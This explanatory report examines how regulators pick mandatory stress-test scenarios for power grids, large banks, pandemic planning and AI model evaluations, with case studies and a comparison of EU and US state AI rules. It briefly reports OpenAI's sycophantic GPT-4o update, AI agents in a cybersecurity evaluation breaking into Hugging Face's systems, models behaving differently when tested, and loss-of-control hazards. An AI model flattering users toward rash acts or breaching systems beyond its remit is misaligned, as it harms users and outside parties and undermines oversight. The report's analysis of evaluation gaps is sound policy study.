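# Choosing mandatory stress-test scenarios when future hazards are not known in advance

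## What a mandatory scenario list is and what it can miss

A mandatory scenario list is a set of extreme events or conditions that a rule requires an organisation to test against. Electricity planners in the United States must simulate how their networks would perform in severe heat and cold. Large American banks undergo a test against a hypothetical recession every year. Developers of the most capable AI models now have testing duties too. The people who write such a list don't know which serious event will come next, so they may leave it out.

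### Hazard, scenario, severity and list

A hazard is a kind of event or behaviour that can cause serious harm, such as extreme cold. A scenario is one version of a hazard, specified closely enough to test. For example, testing a power network against extreme cold requires a scenario with a specific temperature, place and duration.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, keeps a library of such scenarios. For cold in Texas, NERC's *ERO Enterprise Process for TPL-008-1 Benchmark Weather Event Development and Maintenance* (2024) recommends 25 December 1989. This date represents a cold spell from 24 to 26 December, because NERC averages temperatures over the named day and the days on either side. NERC chose three days over a single freezing hour because it assumed that lasting cold strains a grid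 more, as demand builds up and generators go offline.

Severity is how extreme a scenario is. NERC ranks cold events by the three-day average of daily minimum temperatures. The library supports NERC's standard *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, which lets planners use any of the 20 most extreme events in a record of at least 40 years. A planner who replaces the 1989 cold spell with one further down the ranking keeps the same hazard but lowers the severity.

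The mandatory list is the set of hazards or scenarios that the rule requires. NERC's standard has two hazards, heat and cold. For each, the planners in a zone must agree on one common event, called a benchmark event. NERC's *TPL-008-1 Benchmark Temperature Events* (2025) gives daily temperatures for 20 zones, along with each zone's 40 hottest and 40 coldest three-day averages. Planners who disagree with the data may develop their own common events, provided these meet the same criteria.

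A footprint is the area, system or set of uses that one organisation is responsible for and that a hazard would affect. Here it is the part of the grid that a given planner looks after, which is often smaller than a weather system.

### Three settings

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission in the United States, can order NERC to write a standard on a given subject. It ordered one on heat and cold in 2023, and FERC (2025) approved the resulting standard, TPL-008-1. To use a date in the library, grid planners have to turn its weather into a model of the future network, with the demand that such temperatures would bring and with some power stations out of service or running below capacity. They then simulate the loss of a generator, a line or a transformer, and check whether voltages hold, whether equipment overloads and whether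 the failure spreads.

For banks, the Federal Reserve writes the scenario itself. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) applies to 32 banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The "severely adverse" scenario begins with a sudden loss of appetite for risk and leads to a severe global recession. Share prices fall by about 58 percent in three quarters, house prices fall by 30 percent, and unemployment rises from 4.5 to 10 percent. The scenario sets the paths of 28 variables from early 2026 to early 2029. The Federal Reserve emphasizes that the scenario is not a forecast. It tests whether banks could absorb the losses and keep lending.

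In AI, the counterpart to a mandatory scenario list is the evaluation suite, the set of tests that a developer or outside evaluator runs on a model to judge its abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. In the terms used above, AI-assisted cyberattack is a hazard, and a simulated company network that the model is told to break into is a scenario. The scenario's severity depends on how well the network is defended and how much time and help the model or its user gets.

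An AI suite resembles the older lists in that somebody chooses a limited number of tests in advance, a decision such as whether to release the model may depend on the results, and a good result is evidence only about conditions like those tested. Grids change over years, so NERC can reasonably ask for a new assessment every five years. But developers replace or modify AI models within months, and may also change the tools and instructions around a model, so a test result can soon describe a system no longer in use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which grid equipment cannot do. There is also little history of harm from AI to draw on. NERC had 43 years of hourly weather data for the United States, from 1980 to 2022, whereas general-purpose AI models have been in wide use for only a few years, so the people designing a suite must rely much more on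 judgement about what might go wrong.

### What a list is for

Regulators write lists, rather than letting each organisation study whatever it considers dangerous, partly because they want results that can be compared. If two neighbouring grid planners each pick a different cold spell, each may count on importing power from the other at an hour when, in a real freeze, the other would have none to spare. FERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* (2023), the order that led to the new standard, therefore required consistent benchmark events for all planners likely to be hit by the same weather, and ruled out giving them much discretion over the weather conditions they assume. Banks are also easier to compare when they are all tested against the same recession.

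A list also makes a duty enforceable. An auditor can check whether a planner used an event that meets the criteria, but can hardly prove that the planner gave too little thought to winter. FERC doubted that a standard without specific requirements on heat and cold would improve much on existing practice. NERC rates a violation "high" if planners in a zone coordinate but one of their two chosen events fails the criteria, and "severe" if both events fail or a planner does not coordinate at all.

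The third purpose is to establish when planners must act. Under the older planning standard, TPL-001-5.1, planners had to evaluate possible remedies for extreme events but did not have to draw up a plan to carry them out, even when studies showed cascading outages, in which one failure sets off the next across a wide area. The new standard requires a corrective action plan if the modelled network cannot meet its performance requirements during the benchmark event, either with no further failure or after the loss of a single element. Planners need only document possible actions for cases in which two circuits on the same towers fail together and for sensitivity cases, which are reruns with an assumption changed, such as higher demand.

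When a plan is required, the planner can still choose the measures in it, because FERC has no power under the statute to order new lines or power stations. The planner may propose energy efficiency programmes, different maintenance dates or, within limits, controlled cuts in supply. Stress tests affect banks more directly, because the Federal Reserve uses the results to help set how much capital each large bank must hold.

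Some of this preparation also helps in events that aren't on the list. Bank capital absorbs losses whatever caused them, and a stronger grid connection between two regions helps in a heatwave as well as in a freeze. Other measures are narrow. Insulating a power station's pipes against frost, for example, does nothing when the station is short of cooling water. The harm from an incomplete list therefore depends a good deal on which measures people take in response to it.

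### Four ways to miss

The simplest case is a known hazard that was left off the list. TPL-001-5.1 mentioned wildfires, hurricanes and tornadoes among its extreme events but did not specifically require a study of heat or cold, although FERC could point to at least seven major heat and cold events since 2011 that had strained the grid. The standard also included "other events based upon operating experience that may result in wide-area disturbances", which could have covered a freeze, but planners had to decide whether it did. NERC acknowledged that the first version of the new library also omits some hazards, including wildfires, hurricanes, droughts and lulls in renewable generation. Planners must still consider some of these under the older standard, but the new duty to produce a corrective action plan does not apply to hazards missing from the library.

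A list can also include the wrong version of a hazard, such as a heatwave without a drought. One commenter told FERC that studying heat without drought would overstate the available generation, because hydroelectric stations need water and many fossil and nuclear plants need it for cooling. FERC declined to require a separate drought assessment, reasoning in part that the weather data would already include any drought that accompanied a chosen event. That is true, but NERC then selected its events by temperature alone, so a zone's test includes a drought only if its chosen heatwave happened to coincide with one.

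The bank scenario has the same problem, because inflation and risk-free interest rates both fall in its 2026 recession. Coming through that recession shows much less about how a bank would fare in one with rising rates. With AI models, the number of variants grows quickly. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in one phrasing may comply when the user splits it into harmless-looking steps.

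A list can also miss mechanisms that nobody had conceived. These cases are hard to identify because the warning signs tend to look obvious after a disaster. The fair test is whether specialists at the time had described how the harm could come about. If they had, the hazard was known but not selected, and a better way of choosing entries might have prevented the failure. Otherwise, choosing more carefully among known hazards would not have helped. Catch-all clauses tied to operating experience are weak against such mechanisms, since no operator has experienced them. AI test suites are probably more exposed than lists of weather scenarios, because a new ability can let a model cause harm in a way that earlier models could not.

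Finally, a sound list can still miss a party or activity that the rule does not cover. NERC's standard binds planning coordinators and transmission planners, but not the companies that supply gas to power stations. If a supplier's wells freeze, the stations may stop however carefully the planners worked. The standard does not bind generator owners either, though separate rules require them to prepare for cold. The $100 billion threshold similarly excludes smaller banks. An AI rule that applied only on public release would not cover a model that its developer was already using internally. Adding scenarios does not close these gaps; the regulator has to change who or what the rule covers.

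These categories overlap. A freeze might be more severe than the tested scenario and also cut off a fuel supplier that no rule covered. A regulator who then corrected only the scenario's temperature would leave the supplier uncovered.

### The cost of a longer list

Planners could add more scenarios to the list, but each one takes work. The first study in Texas under the new standard covers one heat event and one cold event. *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025) gives a tentative schedule for the study at ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, with work starting in 2026 and the final report due by December 2029. Each event needs a main case and a sensitivity case. Engineers must examine every case both as a snapshot of the network under steady conditions and as a simulation of the moments after a sudden fault. The work won't necessarily be continuous, since the standard's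 duties come into force in stages up to April 2030, but two scenarios are enough to occupy planners for a substantial part of the schedule.

Paperwork adds a little to the cost. FERC estimated annual review and record-keeping, excluding the engineering, at 16,880 hours and about $1.19 million a year across 266 organisations. Finding skilled people may be a tighter constraint than cost. When FERC considered requiring probabilistic studies, which weigh many possible conditions by their likelihood, commenters warned of a shortage of commercial tools and trained staff.

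Adding tests can also mislead planners. Entergy, a utility in the southern United States, warned FERC that overlapping the benchmark events of neighbouring regions could produce a modelled heatwave or freeze much larger than any likely to occur. For example, NERC's library dates the 1989 cold spell to 23 December in central Canada, 24 December in the central United States, 25 December in Texas and 26 December in Florida. A planner who put all four on the same day would be modelling a storm that never happened, and might conclude that no region could help another when some could. Customers would then pay for protection against that storm. The association of state utility regulators asked for a cost-benefit analysis of corrective actions, but FERC declined to require one, noting that the statute does not call for it.

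AI testing has a statistical version of the problem, because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next. Suppose each test has an independent 5 percent chance of flagging a safe model. With 20 tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Evaluators can repeat a failed test or require stronger evidence before acting, but repeating tests takes more work, and a stricter threshold makes it easier to miss a real danger.

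## Hazards that existing lists missed

Whether a longer list is worthwhile depends partly on how often serious harm comes from hazards that the list could have included but didn't. Nobody counts these cases, but there are well-documented failures in banking, public health, electricity and AI. The five described below differ greatly in how much people knew beforehand.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

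Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology and life science companies and put most of the money into long-term bonds. Existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because buyers can get a better return on new ones. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when rates were exceptionally low, and rates then rose steeply in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. Together, these withdrawals were about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

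In the severe scenario of the previous year's stress test, rates moved the other way. The Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) kept the three-month Treasury rate near zero for all 13 quarters and had the ten-year yield drop to 0.75 percent before recovering to 1.5 percent. By mid-March 2023 the actual figures were 4.4 and 3.4 percent (Tully, 2023, *The Fed's 'stress tests' were supposed to save banks*). Even in the baseline scenario, which followed private forecasters, the three-month rate reached only about 1.5 percent by early 2025. A bank with large holdings of long-term bonds would have seen them gain value in the severe scenario.

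The test therefore contained the wrong version of a known hazard. The Federal Reserve had tested rising rates before, in the milder "adverse" scenarios it once ran alongside the severe one. For the 2013 test, the Federal Reserve (2012) issued an adverse scenario that combined a weak economy with a sudden rise in inflation and a rapid increase in rates. In the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2015* (2015), short-term rates climbed to 5.3 percent by the end of 2017. Almost every scenario in other years was a recession with falling inflation and short-term rates, according to CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023).

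The Federal Reserve's design rule helps explain this. Barr (2023), then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, noted in his speech *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing* that the rule requires unemployment to reach at least 10 percent and house prices to fall steeply. Such conditions have usually come with low inflation and falling interest rates. So a rule meant to make the scenario severe also tended to make its interest rates fall. The 2022 test did include rising Treasury yields in a separate market shock, but only banks with large trading operations had to apply it.

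Silicon Valley Bank was also outside the test's coverage. It crossed the $100 billion threshold in June 2021, but the rules gave growing banks a long transition, so its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024. The Federal Reserve calculated that the first test would have come in 2020 under the pre-2019 rules, which had a $50 billion threshold. Correcting only the coverage or only the scenario would have achieved little, because the 2022 test assumed falling rates and a rising-rate scenario would not have applied to an exempt bank.

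The older rules might have helped in other ways. They would have required the bank to run its own stress tests, with scenarios suited to its business. They would also have required enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and in February 2023 the bank would have fallen about 17 percent short. A weaker version, set at 70 percent of the full requirement, was due to apply to the bank later in 2023, and the bank would have met it.

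Even a rising-rate scenario might have produced a reassuring result for this bank. The stress test measures capital, and the bank's official capital left out its unrealised bond losses. Counting the losses on bonds classed as available for sale would have lowered its main capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still far above the 6.5 percent threshold for a well-capitalised bank. But an estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* put 85 percent of the losses on bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity, and those losses would still have been left out. To show the danger, regulators would have had to change what the test measured as well as the scenario.

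The relevant information was available, though some of it came late. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another part of its review, records that an internal risk report in 2021 still focused more on low rates. In June 2022, however, a staff report listed Silicon Valley Bank among the banks with the highest unrealised losses relative to capital, and every bank ranked above it was smaller. The bank had repeatedly breached its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. From July 2022 it also kept failing its own liquidity test, and its managers responded partly by adopting less cautious assumptions.

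Kupiec (2023), in testimony to the Senate banking committee, argued that anyone could see the bank's condition from its ordinary regulatory filings, without a stress test, and that the 2018 law that loosened the rules had nothing to do with the failure. The Federal Reserve's review concluded instead that the law and the rules that followed weakened oversight, but it also found that the warning signs were there. Federal Reserve staff had identified the risk from rising rates and passed the warning upwards, although they had not considered such a fast run on deposits. The review could not establish what effect the warning had on supervision. A better scenario would probably have helped only if someone had been required to act on the result.

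### UK pandemic planning

Unlike a bank stress test, the British government's planning list was not something anyone passed or failed. Its risk assessment described a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for a hazard, and public bodies planned for it. For a pandemic, that scenario was influenza. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations in England, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that planners had relied too much on this single scenario and had concentrated on coping with a disease's impact instead of preventing its spread. They had also given too little thought to how one failure could set off others.

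The influenza scenario was severe enough, but planners had chosen the wrong kind of pandemic. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, the health service had to plan for the death of 2 percent of those infected. Modellers at Imperial College London assumed a rate of about 0.9 percent for Covid-19 in March 2020. In an influenza pandemic, planners could expect existing antiviral drugs to help somewhat, and manufacturers already knew how to make influenza vaccines. Neither was true of a new coronavirus, so early control depended much more on mass testing and contact tracing, and the United Kingdom was not ready to do either on the scale required. A deadlier influenza scenario would have led to more plans for hospital beds and mortuaries, but it would not have prepared the country for testing and contact tracing on that scale.

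Information available at the time would have supported a second scenario. The coronavirus that causes SARS had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. Another coronavirus, MERS, caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015, and the country then expanded its testing capacity. Influenza was still a sensible first choice, because it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. But planners could have seen, without predicting Covid-19, that a serious respiratory virus might not be influenza. The inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst cases and develop an approach that covers a wider range of scenarios.

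Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the inquiry that the government had been slow to act in early 2020 because it was too focused on how likely the worst-case scenario was. That would have been a misuse of even a well-chosen scenario, because scenarios are not forecasts.

### The Iberian blackout, 2025

Shortly after 12:30 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity in less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

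European rules require grid operators to have a defence plan for such emergencies, and one of its main tools is automatic load shedding. When a grid suddenly loses generation, the frequency of the current falls, and relays disconnect some customers to bring supply and demand back into balance. In Spain, however, the problem began when voltage rose too high. Power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, voltage rose further, and more plants disconnected. Load shedding started once the frequency fell but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers does not correct high voltage and can make it worse, because a lightly loaded line tends to raise the voltage.

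The 49-member panel that investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, attributed it to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in how voltage was regulated, rapid cuts in output and generator disconnections. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that the experts consider it the first blackout to result from overvoltage.

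Of the five failures, this one comes closest to having a mechanism that nobody had conceived of, but much of it was familiar. Engineers install overvoltage protection because they know that high voltage damages equipment. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, notes that changes in market schedules on the hour had contributed to oscillations in the past, and that some large generators lacked the devices that damp them. A planner in 2024 could have justified putting high voltage on a list, but it is much less clear that the planner would have specified a scenario in which these separate weaknesses made each other worse, or one fast enough to defeat the existing defences. A test with a single slow rise in voltage, which operators might have had time to correct, could have given a reassuring result.

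### Two failures in AI testing

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had run its usual evaluations, asked experts to try the model, and compared it with the old version among a small group of users. Most results looked good. Some experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it released the update.

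Sycophancy was a known hazard, and OpenAI could almost certainly have included it in its list of tests. The company had already published guidelines instructing its models not to be sycophantic. Researchers at Anthropic, a rival developer, had also measured the behaviour in several AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). But no law required OpenAI to test for it, so the gap was in a list the company had written for itself. OpenAI is also the source of this explanation, though a company has little reason to invent a missing test.

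In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). The harm came from running the evaluation, so a rule that applied only to a model's release would not have covered it.

### Whether hindsight makes the omissions look obvious

Anyone who starts from a disaster and searches backwards will probably find a warning. Large organisations produce many warnings, most of which come to nothing, and nobody writes inquiry reports about those. For example, in the Federal Reserve's 2015 rising-rate scenario, short-term rates passed 5 percent by the end of 2017, when the actual three-month rate was about 1.4 percent. An official reviewing the list in 2018 could reasonably have called the scenario a false alarm and removed it, but five years later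 its absence looked like a blunder.

The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank warns that one failure is poor evidence for how much to blame managers, rules, supervisors or economic conditions. The failure was only one of many that could have happened. If regulators rewrote the list around rising rates alone, they might prepare banks for a repeat of 2023 but not for the next event.

To judge an omission fairly, it helps to choose a date before the event and ask whether the evidence available by then distinguished the hazard from the many other candidates. For Silicon Valley Bank, a suitable date is February 2022, when the Federal Reserve published that year's scenarios. Consumer prices had been rising at an annual rate of about 8.25 percent at the end of 2021, and the Federal Reserve's baseline scenario had interest rates going up. It had also written rising-rate scenarios before.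 The Federal Reserve did not need to predict why rates would rise, because the bank stood to lose heavily in any economy where they rose sharply, as Rosengren and Comati observe in *Failure of SVB Oversight*. The staff report on unrealised losses came four months too late to count, but the other evidence is strong enough to distinguish the hazard without it.

OpenAI's omission is even easier to establish, because the company had named the behaviour in its own guidelines before the update. For the United Kingdom, the evidence by 2018 supported adding some respiratory virus other than influenza, but planners could not have predicted the details of Covid-19 from it. The Iberian blackout is much harder to judge from what was known beforehand. The separate weaknesses were known, but so were many others, and picking out this combination in advance would have taken luck or a very broad search.

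The hindsight objection is right that these five cases cannot show how often lists miss serious events, because they were chosen for being failures. To estimate that, a researcher would need a full set of serious events in each field, including those that organisations survived because a listed test had prepared them. The cases show only that, in at least three of the five, people had enough information beforehand to justify a scenario that the list did not contain.

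### The banks in 2020

Banks can survive a hazard that their stress tests omitted, as the largest American banks did in 2020. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2022* (2022) records that the severe scenario for 2019 was an ordinary recession in which unemployment rose from 3.8 to 10 percent. Unemployment actually reached almost 15 percent in April 2020, after the pandemic closed much of the economy within weeks. The capital that the banks had built up against a recession was also available for losses from a pandemic.

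The COVID-19 pandemic did not fully test how much loss banks' capital could absorb, because the government intervened on a huge scale. Congress sent money to households, raised unemployment benefits and paid for forgivable loans to small businesses. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to near zero and supported the bond markets, and many lenders let borrowers postpone payments. Millions of people who lost their jobs could therefore keep up with their debts. House prices rose and share prices recovered within months, whereas both fall sharply in a severe stress-test scenario.

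In June 2020 the Federal Reserve projected losses for 34 banks without counting part of this help, namely the stimulus payments and the higher unemployment benefits. It projected that the banks' combined capital ratio would fall from 12 percent to between 9.5 and 7.7 percent, depending on which of three paths the economy took. On the two worse paths most banks would remain well capitalised, but several would come close to the minimum. The Federal Reserve then limited dividends and suspended share buybacks at large banks, so it evidently was not certain they were safe.

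On those figures, most of the large banks would probably have had enough capital to get through without the payments to households, though some of the weakest might have needed rescuing or had to cut lending sharply. The estimate is uncertain because it did not remove the effect of every support programme, and Barr warns that models built on past data may fail in something like a pandemic. The outcome in 2020 is therefore reasonable evidence that preparing for one hazard can help with another, but it cannot show that the banks would have managed without public support.

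Capital also protects a bank against only some kinds of harm. Silicon Valley Bank had more capital than the rules required at the end of 2022. It failed ten weeks later because most of its losses were not counted in its capital and its depositors could withdraw their money within a day.

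## Deciding which hazards to name, all at once or in phases

In at least three of the five failures described above, people already knew enough to justify a scenario that was missing from the relevant list. This is a reason to name every hazard that specialists take seriously. But each hazard needs its own data, methods and trained staff, so a rule that covers all of them at once may take years to write or lead to poor tests. A regulator can instead use hazard phasing, which means naming a few hazards first and adding others in stages, though the later stages may never happen.

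### The dispute over drought, storms and fire

When FERC proposed a standard on heat and cold in June 2022, it also asked whether planners should have to study drought, because it was concerned that drought could contribute to transmission outages and reduce what power stations can produce. Drought along the Mississippi affected nuclear plants in Illinois and Minnesota in 2006, and drought in the Midwest forced nuclear and coal plants to cut output or shut down in 2007. FERC also invited comments on whether planners could model other events, such as tornadoes and hurricanes, in the future.

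Several of the 33 sets of comments supported including drought, but they differed on where and how to study it. The American Clean Power Association wanted every region to study it because droughts were already widespread. NERC suggested studying it only in drought-prone areas. A group of trade associations took a similar view, but pointed out that a drought lasts much longer than a heatwave, so planners might need to treat it more like a fuel shortage. They also urged FERC to phase in the types of extreme weather rather than address them all at once.

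Other commenters asked for a much longer list. NERC named high winds, weak winds, dust, smoke, fog and heavy cloud. The Environmental Defense Fund wanted wildfires, hurricanes and tornadoes, and the utility American Electric Power added ice storms and severe windstorms. Southern California Edison worried about landslides on burnt hillsides and rain falling on snow, which can send water over the top of a dam. EPRI proposed that planners choose hazards based on their local area.

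MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, wanted the standard to cover only heat and cold. It argued that extreme temperatures raise demand while customers stay connected, whereas a hurricane or tornado may cut customers off. It also said grid operators would keep preparing for storms in their daily work. The Lower Colorado River Authority in Texas agreed with MISO, adding that planners already modelled drought and other extreme weather under the existing standard. Tri-State, a power cooperative, said forecasts of available generation already adequately accounted for drought.

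FERC limited its final order of June 2023 to heat and cold. It agreed that the other hazards could affect the grid but was "not persuaded" that it should order NERC to address them "at this time". It set no date for returning to the question and named no hazard to consider next.

PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, called the approach "piecemeal" because FERC was writing several transmission planning rules separately, and PJM wanted it to harmonise them. PJM was not objecting to the number of hazards. FERC replied that the main parallel rule rested on a different legal power and looked 20 years ahead, while the weather standard mainly covered the period from six to ten years ahead. FERC acknowledged that combining them might have benefits but said it could make the work unwieldy. A similar argument can be made for adding hazards in stages, and FERC described the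 order as one of a series of actions that build on each other.

### Whether FERC's reasons hold

One of FERC's two reasons for leaving out storms, floods and fires was that their effects tend to be more local than those of heat and cold. The standard is designed to make planners across a region use the same event, but a utility can study flooding at its own substations without agreeing with its neighbours on which event to use.

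But local damage can also affect the power supply in distant regions. FERC's own proposal gives an example from the California heatwave of August 2020. Severe weather earlier that year had damaged transmission equipment in the Northwest, which cut the capacity of a major link to California by as much as 1,250 megawatts and limited the power the state could import from the north during the heatwave. A planner who studied the heatwave alone, with every line in service, would have overestimated those imports. Some storms also cause outages across a wide area, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012 when it cut off power to customers in more than a dozen states.

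FERC's other reason, taken from MISO, was that storms usually reduce demand. This is a good argument for using a different test, because NERC's method estimates electricity use from temperatures, and that doesn't work well for a hurricane that has brought down the lines to people's homes. But an event that lowers demand can still endanger the grid. A sudden loss of demand can raise the voltage, and high voltage set off the Iberian blackout. Ice storms also fit MISO's distinction poorly, because they bring down lines in weather cold enough to raise demand among the customers who still have power.

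Neither reason applies to some of the conditions NERC had asked for. Weak winds, smoke and heavy cloud can cover a large area for days and reduce wind or solar output while demand stays the same or rises. NERC had described these conditions as long-term and widespread. FERC acknowledged that they may affect the grid, but did not explain why a planning standard should leave them out. The omission becomes more serious as a region relies more on wind and solar power.

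Drought also covers wide areas and often comes with hot weather, so FERC needed other grounds for excluding it. It said that the companies responsible for forecasting generation already studied drought, and that operating procedures reduced its effects. It also relied on the weather data to capture drought, although NERC's ranking by temperature does not ensure that they will. It suggested that planners could represent a more severe drought in a sensitivity case.

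That last suggestion became optional in practice. According to NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 896 Directives* (2024), a sensitivity case must change at least one of generation, demand or transfers of power between areas. A planner can meet this requirement by raising demand while assuming that every reservoir is full. A planner who models a severe drought as a sensitivity case, and finds that the grid would fail, still doesn't have to produce a corrective action plan. Yet in its own order, FERC cited a warning from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration that climate change is making heatwaves and droughts coincide more often.

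The better defence of limiting the standard to heat and cold is practical. FERC noted that planners had no established guidance or tools for choosing benchmark events, even for those two hazards. Heat and cold also had the strongest record of harm. The seven events since 2011 were four cold spells and three heatwaves, and in the cold spells operators had to cut off customers to prevent a collapse. The 2011 freeze alone affected nearly 4.4 million customers in Texas. In December 2022, while FERC was considering the comments, Winter Storm Elliott forced some utilities to use rolling blackouts. NERC had 18 months to write the standard, and studying smoke or floods would have needed different data and models.

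These facts justify starting with heat and cold, but not leaving the next stage without a date. The older standard is a weak substitute because it doesn't require planners to fix the problems they find. It covers drought and smoke only through a catch-all clause, which FERC had just judged inadequate for heat and cold. NERC could still propose a standard on other hazards without an order from FERC, but an order would have given it a deadline.

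### Phasing hazards and phasing duties

FERC did order another kind of phasing, compliance phasing, which brings duties into force in stages for hazards already on the list. FERC had proposed giving NERC one year to write the standard, with compliance beginning within a year of approval. PJM and the transmission owners in MISO's area thought one year was too little time to write it. PJM added that grid operators would then need more than a year to turn the standard into working methods and manuals. American Electric Power asked for at least two years to introduce simulations of the moments after a sudden fault. NERC asked whether planners had to finish everything, including corrective action plans, in the first year or only start.

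FERC extended NERC's deadline for writing the standard to 18 months. This let NERC use reports that FERC was ordering at the same time on how transmission companies assess their vulnerability to extreme weather. FERC also dropped the idea of full compliance within a year. NERC could set separate dates for building the models, carrying out the studies and preparing corrective action plans, as long as the work began within 12 months of approval and every requirement had a clear deadline.

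The two kinds of phasing give planners different incentives to prepare. A planner who has several years to complete a study of extreme cold knows the duty is coming, so has reason to hire staff and collect data. The main risk is that a freeze may arrive before the work is finished. A planner with no duty to study drought has much less reason to prepare, so the industry may be no readier when a drought rule is eventually adopted. Hazard phasing does let regulators reuse what they learn from the first hazards. For example, the weather zones that NERC drew for heat and cold might serve as a starting point for drought or weak winds.

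A regulator can get much of both benefits by naming more hazards at the start and setting a later deadline for those that lack a usable test. Drought would have suited this approach. NERC and the trade associations already agreed that it belonged in the standard, at least in dry regions, and the main difficulty was working out how to study it. FERC could have given NERC two more years to propose a method while the heat and cold requirements went ahead.

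### The hazards listed in AI rules

Lawmakers writing rules for AI have faced the same choice with much less history to guide them. The European Commission has published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. The chapter names four hazards as "specified systemic risks".

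In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. California's law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk", and its definition of that term serves as the list of hazards. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as "virtually identical" to those in California and New York.

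| Hazard | EU code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to develop | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |
| Cyberattack | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | An attack by the model itself without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
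| Manipulation | Strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Not listed |
| Other crimes | Not listed separately | Conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it |

These lists name hazards rather than scenarios. None of the rules prescribes a particular laboratory task or simulated network, so developers decide how to test for each hazard.

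### How the EU code handles hazards beyond the four

Developers who sign the code must assess all four hazards for every covered model. They must also look for others in a set order, starting with a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives examples, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. Developers must also take account of past incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and any warnings from the EU's AI Office or its scientific panel.

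Next, the developer considers how quickly each candidate risk could cause harm, whether anyone could reverse the harm, and whether it could set off other risks. It also considers what might produce the harm, such as a model's ability to act without supervision, a tendency to deceive, or access to outside tools. For each risk that remains, the developer writes scenarios and evaluates the model, including with some open-ended testing. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that this goes further than earlier practice because companies must consider specific types of risk.

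This is much better than a catch-all clause, because an official can ask to see the list of candidates and the reasons for dropping each one. However, the developer makes the first judgement, and finding another risk means more work and possibly a delayed release. The code also limits the search to risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely.

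OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how this limit could matter. A developer following the code would have had reason to consider flattery that encourages rash behaviour, because the code lists public mental health as an example. But much weaker models can also flatter users, so the developer could plausibly have concluded that the risk was not specific to advanced capabilities and left it out. It would be harder to treat sycophancy as one of the four named hazards, because the code defines harmful manipulation as a strategic attempt to influence large populations or important decision-makers.

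Stricter rules also apply to the named hazards when a developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release. For each of the four, the European Commission requires measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. The developer must estimate when one of its models will pass the highest level reached so far. For an additional hazard, the developer may use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This gives the developer some freedom where measurement is immature, but it also allows a developer to list a hazard without any clear point at which it must act.

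The experts who led the drafting of the code doubted whether the AI Office could give the warnings that part of this process relies on. In a statement accompanying the code, they wrote that no one at the office was responsible for studying frontier developments and working out how these affected its work. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit. Without one, the office may learn about a new hazard from the developers it is supposed to warn.

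### What the state laws leave out

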